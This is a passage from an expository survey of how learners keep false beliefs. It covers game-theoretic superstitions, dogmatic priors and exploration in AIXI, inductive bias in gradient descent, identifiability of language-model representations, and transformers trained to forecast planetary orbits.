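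They conclude that patient people would find out the truth about lightning but not about the river. In their model, young people start out believing what their society teaches them and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Because they have long lives ahead of them, it is worth committing a few crimes to see what happens. They discover that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, so they go on committing crimes and the belief dies out.

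In the river example, young people who commit crimes learn that witnesses accuse them and that many of the accused drown. They conclude that crime doesn't pay, which is true. The superstition is that a witness who accuses an innocent person is in more danger than an honest witness. This is false because innocent people are just as likely to drown as guilty ones. But a person can test the belief only after witnessing a crime, and crimes are rare because people believe that crime doesn't pay.

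A lesson is worth less if there will be few chances to use it. If someone can use a lesson with probability q in each future period, the expected number of uses, discounted for time, is

q × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = q × δ / (1 − δ).

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 99 for someone who could commit a crime in every period, but only about 0.1 for someone who witnesses a crime once in a thousand periods. A witness who thinks a false accusation would probably be fatal has little reason to try one.

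Fudenberg and Levine express the difference as the number of steps each belief is from ordinary play. The belief about lightning is one step away, because anyone can test it by committing a crime. The belief about false accusations is two steps away, because someone has to commit a crime and then a witness has to lie. Fudenberg and Levine prove that if people live long enough and are patient enough, their behavior can settle only where nobody could do better by changing their own strategy alone, which rules out the lightning superstition. They also prove that false beliefs two steps away can survive in a class of games that includes the river game.

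The river is necessary because without it, witnesses would know they risked nothing by lying. They would accuse whomever they liked, and real criminals would go free.

The second proof shows that the superstition can survive given suitable priors, not that it must. It also assumes that opportunities to lie are rare. If some crimes happen whatever people believe, sufficiently patient witnesses will experiment by lying. A person who witnesses a crime once in a thousand periods but has a discount factor of 0.99999 can expect to use the lesson about 100 times. The argument also fails if witnesses can create their own opportunities, like a doctor who murders his wife and blames a stranger. Fudenberg and Levine admit that they know little about how common such private crimes were in Hammurabi's time, but point out that people will soon doubt someone who keeps claiming to have witnessed serious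 crimes.

### An agent that is afraid of hell

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a prior under which a Bayesian agent may never try anything new. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent whose Solomonoff prior favors environments that short programs can describe. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, discounting later rewards. A program's length depends on the programming language, so the choice of language determines the prior.

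The construction works for any policy that a computer could carry out, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Take "always do nothing" as an example. Let ξ (xi) be the average of all the environments, weighted by AIXI's ordinary prior. Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the environment sends it to "hell", where every reward is zero forever. The new prior, which they call dogmatic, is

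½ × (the environment with hell) + ε/2 × ξ,

where ε (epsilon) is a small positive number. The weights don't add up to one, but only their ratio matters here.

While the agent obeys the policy, both parts of the prior give the same probability to everything it observes. The odds in favor of the environment with hell therefore stay at 1 to ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains 99 percent sure that disobedience leads to hell, even if hell doesn't exist.

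Leike and Hutter prove that the agent will obey for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε, on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. The proof compares two numbers. Obedience has the same value under both parts of the prior, and that value is more than ε. Disobedience is worth 0 if hell exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is at most

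ε / (1 + ε),

which is less than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent will disobey only if it expects obedience to earn 0.01 or less, however much it could really gain by disobeying.

This can make a very capable agent do worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and the policy gets only every third digit right. The agent will follow the policy and score one third, though random guessing would score one half. An agent that maximized only the next reward would do better. Once it foresaw that the policy's next guess would be wrong, it would lose no reward by departing from it.

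This is consistent with the limit on a Bayesian learner's prediction errors, because AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but not the rewards of policies it doesn't follow. Choosing a different programming language changes the number of prediction errors by only a limited amount, but Leike and Hutter show that it can change AIXI's behavior completely.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this prior is unnatural, but it is hard to say exactly why. They considered requiring that programs be easy to translate between the chosen language and some standard one. This would do little to rule out the dogmatic language, because translating ordinary programs into it adds only about seven bits if ε is 0.01. Someone would also still have to choose the standard language.

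A dogmatic prior can trap Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, not only AIXI, though there are exceptions among simpler environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of AIXI to groups of agents that also predict their own actions. It proves that if the agents' hypotheses include the truth, their behavior approaches a state in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. As with the woman and the restaurant, those beliefs may still lead an agent to choose something other than the best action.

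### Exploring on purpose

One remedy is to make the learner explore even when it expects exploring to turn out worse, for example by acting at random now and then. This is enough for the choice between the safe and the risky option, but Cohen and colleagues point out that in more complicated environments, random exploration can miss opportunities that come up more and more rarely.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores in a less random way. The learner draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then updates its beliefs and draws again. In the example with the risky option, each draw has a 30 percent chance of picking the hypothesis that the rate is 0.8, in which case the learner tries the option. The chance that it hasn't tried the option after ten draws is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. An agent with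 the dogmatic prior would also escape eventually, because if ε is 0.01, about one draw in 101 comes from the ordinary part of the prior.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling works in a very broad range of environments, as long as the learner's prior gives the true environment some probability. The expected gap between the learner's future reward and the most it could get from its present position shrinks to zero. The theorem gives no rate, so this could take a very long time.

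The posterior probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the learner keeps drawing it and acting on it. If a false hypothesis predicts a better outcome, the learner will eventually draw that hypothesis too, test the prediction and find that it is wrong.

Thompson sampling still leaves some false beliefs uncorrected. The learner's posterior settles on environments that the learner can't distinguish from the true one, but these may still differ from it. Thompson sampling also tests an action only if it is part of the best plan under some hypothesis the learner might draw. If the woman is certain that the restaurant is worse than her own cooking and is unsure only about how much worse, she will eat at home whichever hypothesis she draws. A method called BayesExp avoids this by having the learner spend some periods on the actions expected to be most informative, whether or not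 they seem likely to bring a high reward.

Exploring can also lose more reward than the knowledge gains. In an example from Leike and colleagues, with numbers added here, a learner faces 101 slot machines. The first always gives 0.99 points, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A learner that knows this, but not which machine gives 1, can play the first machine for 100 rounds and score only 1 point less than the best possible total, but it never finds the best machine. Thompson sampling tries the other machines from the start until it finds the best one, which takes about 50 tries on average and loses about 50 points.

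### When a mistake can't be undone

Thompson sampling guarantees good performance only from the learner's present position onward. If the learner falls into a trap it can't escape, every action is equally bad, so any action counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that a learner with this guarantee has to explore every trap, in case one contains a large reward. To bound the learner's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with following the best policy from the beginning, they have to assume that it can recover from its mistakes. Under that assumption, the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

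Cohen and colleagues prove a formal version of this. They consider agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, and assume that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly perfect rewards forever. Any event that such an agent could cause will then, with probability one, either happen or become impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. They call it incapacitated because a person or an autopilot with no way of destroying itself could not do much else either.

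The proof uses a hypothesis that predicts the same observations as the truth for everything the agent has done so far. Suppose the agent has tried a dangerous action ten times and plans never to try it again. Another possible environment is identical up to this point, but an eleventh try would bring perfect rewards forever. An agent that stopped at ten would miss those rewards, so it wouldn't have the guarantee. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries, so an agent with the guarantee must keep trying the action for as long as the opportunity recurs. If each try has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37 percent after 100 tries and at most about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

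As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. AIXI ordinarily behaves in a similar way, since it may decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, but it means accepting that some false beliefs will never be corrected, because a learner that refuses every potentially fatal experiment will sometimes refuse a harmless one.

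They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This guarantee assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Exploration is also only as safe as the mentor. If the mentor shares Mentee's false belief that a harmless option is dangerous, and so avoids it, Mentee won't learn from the mentor that the option is safe.

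## How gradient descent chooses among networks with equal loss

A woman who avoids a restaurant could still decide to try it, but a neural network that learns from a fixed set of examples can't gather new ones. If two networks give the same outputs for all of those examples, they have the same loss, even if their outputs differ on other inputs. Something other than the data must therefore determine which network training produces.

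### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a café charges a dollar for a coffee and gives away the lids. A program has to predict y, the day's takings in dollars, from x₁, the number of coffees sold, and x₂, the number of lids used. All three are measured as differences from their usual values. The truth is y = x₁, but every coffee in the training data was sold with a lid, so x₁ = x₂ every day.

The program predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the average squared error. If x is the shared value of x₁ and x₂, its error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)x, and each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount:

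change in w₁ = change in w₂ = −step size × (w₁ + w₂ − 1) × average of x².

If both weights start at zero, they rise together until they add up to one, at (0.5, 0.5). The program then assigns fifty cents to each coffee and fifty cents to each lid. Its error is zero on every training day, so the gradient is also zero, and more days like these wouldn't change the weights.

Because the weights always change by the same amount, the difference between them never changes. If w₁ − w₂ starts at d, training ends at

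w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2.

The program reaches the truth, (1, 0), only if the difference d is 1 at the start. Training doesn't change d, just as no number of machine flips could change the gambler's odds on the coin against the machine.

Random noise in the data doesn't change d. Programs usually train on small random batches of examples, and the café might record its takings wrongly, but each example still pushes both weights equally. Noise added directly to the weights would change d, but would be as likely to move it away from the truth as toward it.

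Regularization adds a penalty to the loss that favors some weights over others. The most common kind, weight decay, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Among the pairs that add up to one, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.5, while the truth has 1. So even if a program started at the truth, weight decay would slowly pull it away.

The result also depends on how the program represents its inputs and weights. If the café counts lids in packs of ten, x₂ is a tenth as large, so each update changes its weight by a tenth as much, and each unit of that weight adds a tenth as much to the predicted total. Starting from zero, the program ends up assigning about 99 cents to each coffee and one cent to each lid. If each weight is instead the square of an adjustable number, gradient descent with small steps preserves the ratio of the weights rather than their difference, so a small initial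 difference becomes a large one.

| Training | Dollars per coffee | Dollars per lid | Prediction for one more coffee and one fewer lid (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights start at 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weights start at 0.6 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Any start, with slight weight decay | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | about 0 |
| Start at 0 and 0, lids counted in tens | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
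| Weights start at 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| The same start, with squared numbers as weights | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Every row fits the training data perfectly, except the one with weight decay, which fits almost perfectly. Counting lids in tens gives nearly the right answer, but only by luck. If the café had counted coffees in tens instead, the program would have attributed almost all the takings to the lids.

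### One day with fewer lids

Now suppose the café sells one more coffee than usual but uses one fewer lid, because some customers brought their own cups. The input is (1, −1) and the takings are up by a dollar, but a program with weights (0.5, 0.5) predicts no change. The old data require w₁ + w₂ = 1 and the new day requires w₁ − w₂ = 1, so the weights must be (1, 0).

Someone solving these equations would need only one such day. Gradient descent may need far longer if such days are rare. Suppose they make up 0.1 percent of the data and that the input is (1, 1) on all other days. Let s = w₁ + w₂ − 1 be the error in the sum of the weights, and t = w₁ − w₂ − 1 the error in their difference. Each step multiplies

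s by 1 − 2 × 0.999 × step size,

t by 1 − 2 × 0.001 × step size.

With a step size of 0.1, s falls below 1 percent of its initial value in 21 steps, while t takes about 23,000. If the weights start at zero, then after a hundred steps the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.0005, and the weights are about 0.51 and 0.49. The program has hardly begun to learn that lids are free, although the average loss alone might suggest that it has finished learning.

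Further training would correct this program, because its data now distinguish the truth from the alternatives. Counting each rare day 999 times would make both errors shrink at the same rate.

### Harmless and harmful equivalence

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every possible input. This equivalence is harmless as long as nobody changes the weights. The equivalence between (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) is harmful because the two agree only on the training inputs.

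Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied both kinds. They began with linear networks that multiply the input by a matrix of weights W₁ to get a hidden representation, then multiply that by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation but not the output, so they could choose weights for which the hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

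They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits. They altered it until its hidden activity for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants, while requiring its answers for all the training images to stay the same.

They also altered digit networks in ways that didn't affect their answers on the training data. Some changes were harmless, such as duplicating neurons (the network's simple computing units) and halving the outgoing weights, or adding neurons with no outgoing weights. Another altered the weights for combinations of pixels that never occur in the training images, much as coffees and lids never moved in opposite directions in the café's data. When they added noise to the images, only the networks with this last change made more errors, because the noise produced the missing combinations.

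Braun and colleagues then asked what might favor one hidden representation over another. In linear networks, neither accuracy on new data nor resistance to noisy inputs is enough to make the representation reflect the structure of the task. Resistance to noise in the weights is. The model that multiplies its input by u and then by v shows why. If independent noise with variance σ² disturbs both weights, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is

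σ² × (u² + v²) + σ⁴.

If two weights u and v have a product of six, u² + v² is 37 when they are 1 and 6, 13 when they are 2 and 3, and 12, the minimum, when both are √6. Weight decay penalizes this sum, so it also favors equal weights.

The analysis describes which solutions exist, but not which ones gradient descent will reach. It is complete only for linear networks with two layers of weights. For nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues constructed many equivalent solutions, but nobody has described all of them.

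Even when two networks give the same output for every input, the difference in their weights can matter if training resumes. Suppose the target changes from six times the input to seven times. The first small step changes the product uv by an amount proportional to u² + v², so it moves the product nearly three times as far with weights of 1 and 6 as with 2 and 3. After the same training step, the two networks would give different outputs.

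### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network drew each picture by turning the position of every pixel into a color. Visitors eventually bred a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout as the skull network, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

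The networks produce the images in very different ways. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained copy, the two sides become symmetrical only in the last layer, and changing a weight distorts the image in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organization a fractured entangled representation, because it splits one regularity into separate pieces and mixes things that should be independent. They suspect that large AI models have such representations too.

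Their evidence for this is much weaker. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had no single procedure for addition. GPT-4 got such sums right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it could have learned either a single procedure or separate procedures for more cases. They also say that their experiments covered only conventional training on a toy problem, and that more data or a different architecture might repair the representations.

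Architecture seems to affect which solution gradient descent finds. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) slightly changed each weight in networks that draw pictures and had an AI model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks trained by gradient descent did best on this test at a particular depth, which varied from picture to picture. Wiring also mattered, since removing neurons that duplicated others gave better results than three standard methods of shrinking a network to the same size, all of which scored zero. So gradient descent can find more orderly solutions, at least in small image networks.

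Regularization can also help. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's hidden activity, and penalized the main network when the reconstruction was poor. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly produced nearly the same picture as an ordinary network, but its hidden activity was more regular.

They also tried the method on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with remainders. With weight decay alone, one network answered at least 99 percent of the training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to do as well on problems it hadn't seen. For most of that time it got almost none of the new problems right. Researchers call such delayed success grokking. Adding the penalty of Sheppard and colleagues cut the number of steps to about a twelfth. A network that had memorized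 the answers did almost as well on the training problems as one that could divide, so the choice between them depended largely on regularization.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether a network's organization affects what it learns next. They built networks by hand to compute the absolute value of x, whose graph is a V, so that a single weight controlled the slope of both sides. They compared these with networks trained from scratch on the same function. Then they repeatedly trained both kinds on positive numbers only, first to change the slope and then to change it back. The hand-built networks preserved the left side of the V much better, but if the new slope was too different from the old one, training broke their organization.

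An orderly representation can still be false. Lehman and Stanley point out that the V matches a triangle wave, a repeating zigzag, between −1 and 1. A network could represent either shape neatly. If the truth is the V but the network has learned the triangle wave, it will predict 0 at x = 2 instead of 2.

### Language models with the same test loss

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually test it on unseen text from the same source as its training text. In *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) use three case studies to argue that even a perfect score on this test leaves some important behavior undetermined.

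In the first, they trained small language models on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the models beginnings that break the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether the models still obeyed the first, in this case by adding two b's. Such beginnings never occur in the training or test data, so the loss is the same whatever the models do next.

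On average, the models completed 43.7 percent of these strings with matching numbers of a's and b's, while untrained models never did. The researchers trained other models with additional examples that either encouraged or discouraged following the first rule. These models reached the same test loss but obeyed the rule at very different rates. The 43.7 percent rate must therefore come from the inductive bias of the models and their training, since following the rule on these strings didn't lower the loss.

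The second case study concerns behavior that the data test only very rarely. Language models can often pick up a task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Reizinger and colleagues proved that in a simplified setting, a model with this ability has a near-copy without it, and that the two can be as close as one likes in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of fit used earlier. The near-copy swaps the two most likely answers after certain long prompts. If such prompts make up a billionth of the data, and the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, swapping them adds

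10⁻⁹ × (0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6)) = 8 × 10⁻¹¹

to the divergence. No realistic test would detect such a small difference in average loss, though it changes the model's answer every time one of these prompts comes up. This proves that a low loss doesn't guarantee in-context learning, and leaves open how often training would produce a model that lacks it.

The third is a 2023 experiment in which researchers embedded a small language model in a larger one without changing its outputs. Ordinary training of the larger architecture produced a different model with the same loss. After further training on a new task, the two models differed in accuracy by 10 percent. As with the weights u and v, models that predict equally well can differ in how they respond to further training.

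Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive bias to a prior over models, because training reaches some solutions more often than others with equal loss. They add that the bias can help if it favors useful behavior that the loss doesn't measure. In the café example, the bias of plain gradient descent was unhelpful, but it would have been ideal if the café had charged fifty cents each for a coffee and a lid.

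### When the outputs determine the representation

Some mathematical results seem to conflict with this. If two language models give exactly the same probabilities, under certain conditions their final representations must be the same up to a linear transformation, meaning that multiplying one by a fixed matrix gives the other.

The results cover models that work out the probability of a next token y after a text x from two lists of numbers, f(x) for the text and g(y) for the token:

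P(y | x) is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Most language models have this form, and f(x) is their representation of the text in the last layer. Comparing each token with a reference token y₀ gives

log P(y | x) − log P(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose a second model, with lists f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. The left side is then the same for both models, so the right side must be too. If f(x) contains M numbers, using M different tokens gives M equations, which we can write as L f(x) = L′ f′(x). The rows of L are the differences g(y) − g(y₀). If L has an inverse, then

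f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x).

The matrix L⁻¹L′ is the same for every text, which proves the claim.

The main assumption is that L has an inverse. Researchers call this diversity, and they usually also require the representations f(x) to vary in all M directions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider diversity easy to satisfy. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in its representation. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats diversity as a condition on the model more than on the data.

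*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and allows the two representations to have different sizes. The linear relation then covers only the parts of the representations that affect the output probabilities, and the other parts can differ freely. Under further conditions, if one model has a given linear property in the parts that affect the probabilities, every model with the same probabilities has it too. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

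These theorems are consistent with the case studies of Reizinger and colleagues. Two models that continue "abaa" differently don't give the same probabilities for every text, so the theorems don't apply to them. The theorems also compare models with each other, not with the world. Two models that agree on all these probabilities will have matching representations even if both are wrong.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) connects a model's representation of a text to the hidden concepts that produced the text, such as its topic or the writer's mood. It proves that the representation is approximately a linear transformation of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. Experiments with several families of language models fit this result. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that classifiers with enough capacity similarly recover the hidden variables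 relevant to the classification, up to linear mixing.

The theorem of Liu and colleagues requires more than diversity. Training must find the true next-token probabilities, and the probabilities of the concepts must not change too sharply from one token to another. The most important assumption for this question is that the text and its next token almost determine the concepts behind them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where two different explanations fit the same text equally well, as the heavy coin and the faulty machine fit the same record of flips.

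### Nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee similar representations. They constructed pairs of models that arrange the representations of the classes in different orders, so that no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening the vectors g(y) makes both models more confident in the same answers. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a measure of how linearly related the representations are, which is 1 for a perfect match, stayed at about 0.001 or below.

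This is possible because the divergence gives very little weight to improbable answers. Suppose two models are almost certain that a photograph shows a cat. One gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million, and the other one in a trillion. This difference adds only about 0.000013 to the divergence, but the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by almost 14, and the derivation above depends on those logarithms.

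Nielsen and colleagues also found this kind of difference between networks trained to classify photographs. In one network, the representations of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, while in another they lay between those of cars and horses. The networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but scored only 0.55 on the measure of linear similarity. However, the divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so this pair shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but not that this can happen when their outputs are nearly identical. The representations also had only two dimensions, far fewer than in ordinary models. In simpler experiments, wider networks tended to have more similar representations.

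A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that the answer depends on how one measures closeness. If the models' logits, the scores from which they calculate probabilities, are close enough on average, then their representations must be nearly linearly related. A small divergence guarantees this only if no probability is too close to zero. If every probability is at least τ (tau), and τ is less than a third, then

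(logit distance)² ≤ 4 × (log τ)² / τ × divergence.

A model with 50,000 tokens must give at least one of them a probability of 1/50,000 or less, so the number multiplying the divergence is at least 23 million. In practice, some probabilities are much smaller, which makes the guarantee useless.

So the positive results require the models to agree on unlikely tokens as well as likely ones, and on every text the conclusion is meant to cover. Ordinary training doesn't ensure either, because it rewards a model for the probability it gives to the token that came next, averaged over the training texts.

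This affects distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by minimizing the divergence between the two models' outputs. Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained this way on images could match the teacher's predictions while losing much of its internal structure. A linear test could recover certain attributes of the pictured objects from the teacher's representation but often not from the student's. Students trained instead to match the teacher's logits preserved more of these attributes. The theorems apply only to the last layer, and it is still an open problem whether matching the outputs also constrains earlier layers.

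## Predicting planetary orbits with the wrong physics

Planetary orbits are a good test of what a network learns from prediction, because we know the physics that governs them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found rules that forecast where the planets would be. Later that century, Newton explained those rules with his law of gravity. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about whether a neural network trained to forecast orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

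### Two ways to forecast a planet

Kepler's method is geometric. Each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. To forecast a position, an astronomer fits an ellipse to past positions and works out how far along it the planet will be. If e is the ellipse's eccentricity (how stretched it is) and M is the share of the orbital period that has passed since the planet was closest to the sun, written as an angle, the astronomer solves Kepler's equation

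M = E − e × sin E

for E, an angle that gives the planet's place on the ellipse.

To predict an orbit with Newton's physics, an astronomer needs only the planet's current position and velocity. The sun's pull falls with the square of the distance, so the astronomer can calculate the pull from the planet's position, use it to work out the planet's position and velocity a short time later, and repeat.

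For one planet orbiting a much heavier star, both methods give the same positions forever, so they are observationally equivalent relative to records of undisturbed orbits. They differ if something disturbs the orbit. Suppose the star suddenly lost half its mass. On a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass m,

speed² = Gm/r, and escape speed² = 2Gm/r.

Halving m makes the escape speed equal to the planet's speed, so under Newton's law the planet escapes. Someone who extrapolated from the old ellipse would expect it to keep orbiting.

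### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the planets' positions weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the rest, producing 20 billion training tokens. They calculated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation and ignored the planets' pulls on each other, so the data contained no orbits disturbed by other planets, as Uranus's is.

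They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next bins. It had 109 million weights. On new solar systems, its forecasts had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

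The researchers then trained the network further, or fine-tuned it, to predict the size and direction of the force on each planet in our solar system. For this they used the true force at 1 percent of the points. The network's predictions for the other points were poor.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for a short formula to describe its predictions. The right formula is

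F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

The search found a different formula for each sample, which suggests that no short formula described the network's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude instead that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But each sample consisted of 1,000 points drawn at random from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If it had consistently applied a simple wrong law, such as a pull that falls with the cube of the distance, the search should have found that law every time.

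The comparison with the statistical method was also uneven. The statistical method received m₁ as an input, but the network couldn't work it out from the positions, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data. The solar system result doesn't have this problem, because they removed the masses by scaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be worked out from the bodies' motion around their common center. The search still returned a wrong formula, m₁/exp(r).

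Finally, they tried three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the other 440 were poor, even though such models train on a lot of text about physics. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test of what a network has learned. Their inductive bias probe looks at how the network generalizes from a few examples. The simplest case is their lattice task, in which an agent starts at one end of a row of up to five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put. The network sees only the list of moves. The state is the agent's current position, so "right, right, left" and "right, stay" lead to the same state. The probe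 works as follows:

1. Give each state a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of its final state.
3. Have the copy label new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the labels that the copies give to pairs of new sequences.

The two measures are

respecting state = share of same-state pairs that get the same label,

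distinguishing state = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get the same label.

A network that labels everything 1 always gives the same state the same label, but it never distinguishes between different states. Since the labels are random, even a perfect network gives two different states the same label half the time, so the researchers rescale both measures to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

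They also used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on an eight-by-eight board. The networks trained on lists of moves from 20 million games, and the state was the arrangement of pieces on the board.

| Network | Top prediction is a legal move | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five-position lattice | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
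| LSTM (an older design), five-position lattice | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer with no Othello training | – | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning to predict Othello moves almost perfectly didn't improve the transformer's score for respecting state, and it lowered the score for distinguishing states. But the training helped on other tasks that depend on the board. When the researchers fine-tuned transformers to judge which color had more pieces, the one trained on Othello was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the untrained one. So a low score on the probe doesn't mean a network has learned nothing useful about the board.

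The networks seem partly to group states by which moves are legal next. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors but allowed exactly the right moves. This makes sense because a transformer has access to all the earlier moves at every step, so to predict the next move it needs only the features of the board that affect that move.

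For orbits, the state consists of the masses and the planet's relative position and velocity. The random labels are numbers calculated from the state. The orbit network's outputs were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones.

### A blurred map of space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure inside the network that Vafa's group had released. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. If the network had learned this well, a weighted sum of those numbers should give the bin's true coordinate. The best weighted sum reached an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

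Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate distances reliably, and so can't calculate a force that depends on distance. They concede that the network might store the map in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The network probably does keep more precise information somewhere, because its forecasts were so accurate.

To find out what improves the map, they trained small networks on simple waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the map was roughly

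1 − R² = 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the gains from extra data had slowed considerably by 100 million tokens, but reducing the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal.

The bins also make the sun's pull hard to detect. They covered 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the sun), so each was about 0.014 AU wide. If the sun stopped pulling on Earth for a week, Earth would end up less than one bin from where it would otherwise be. For Jupiter, the difference would be a small fraction of a bin. Almost nothing about the pull on Jupiter can therefore be inferred from three consecutive weekly positions, and a network has to combine many positions to forecast well.

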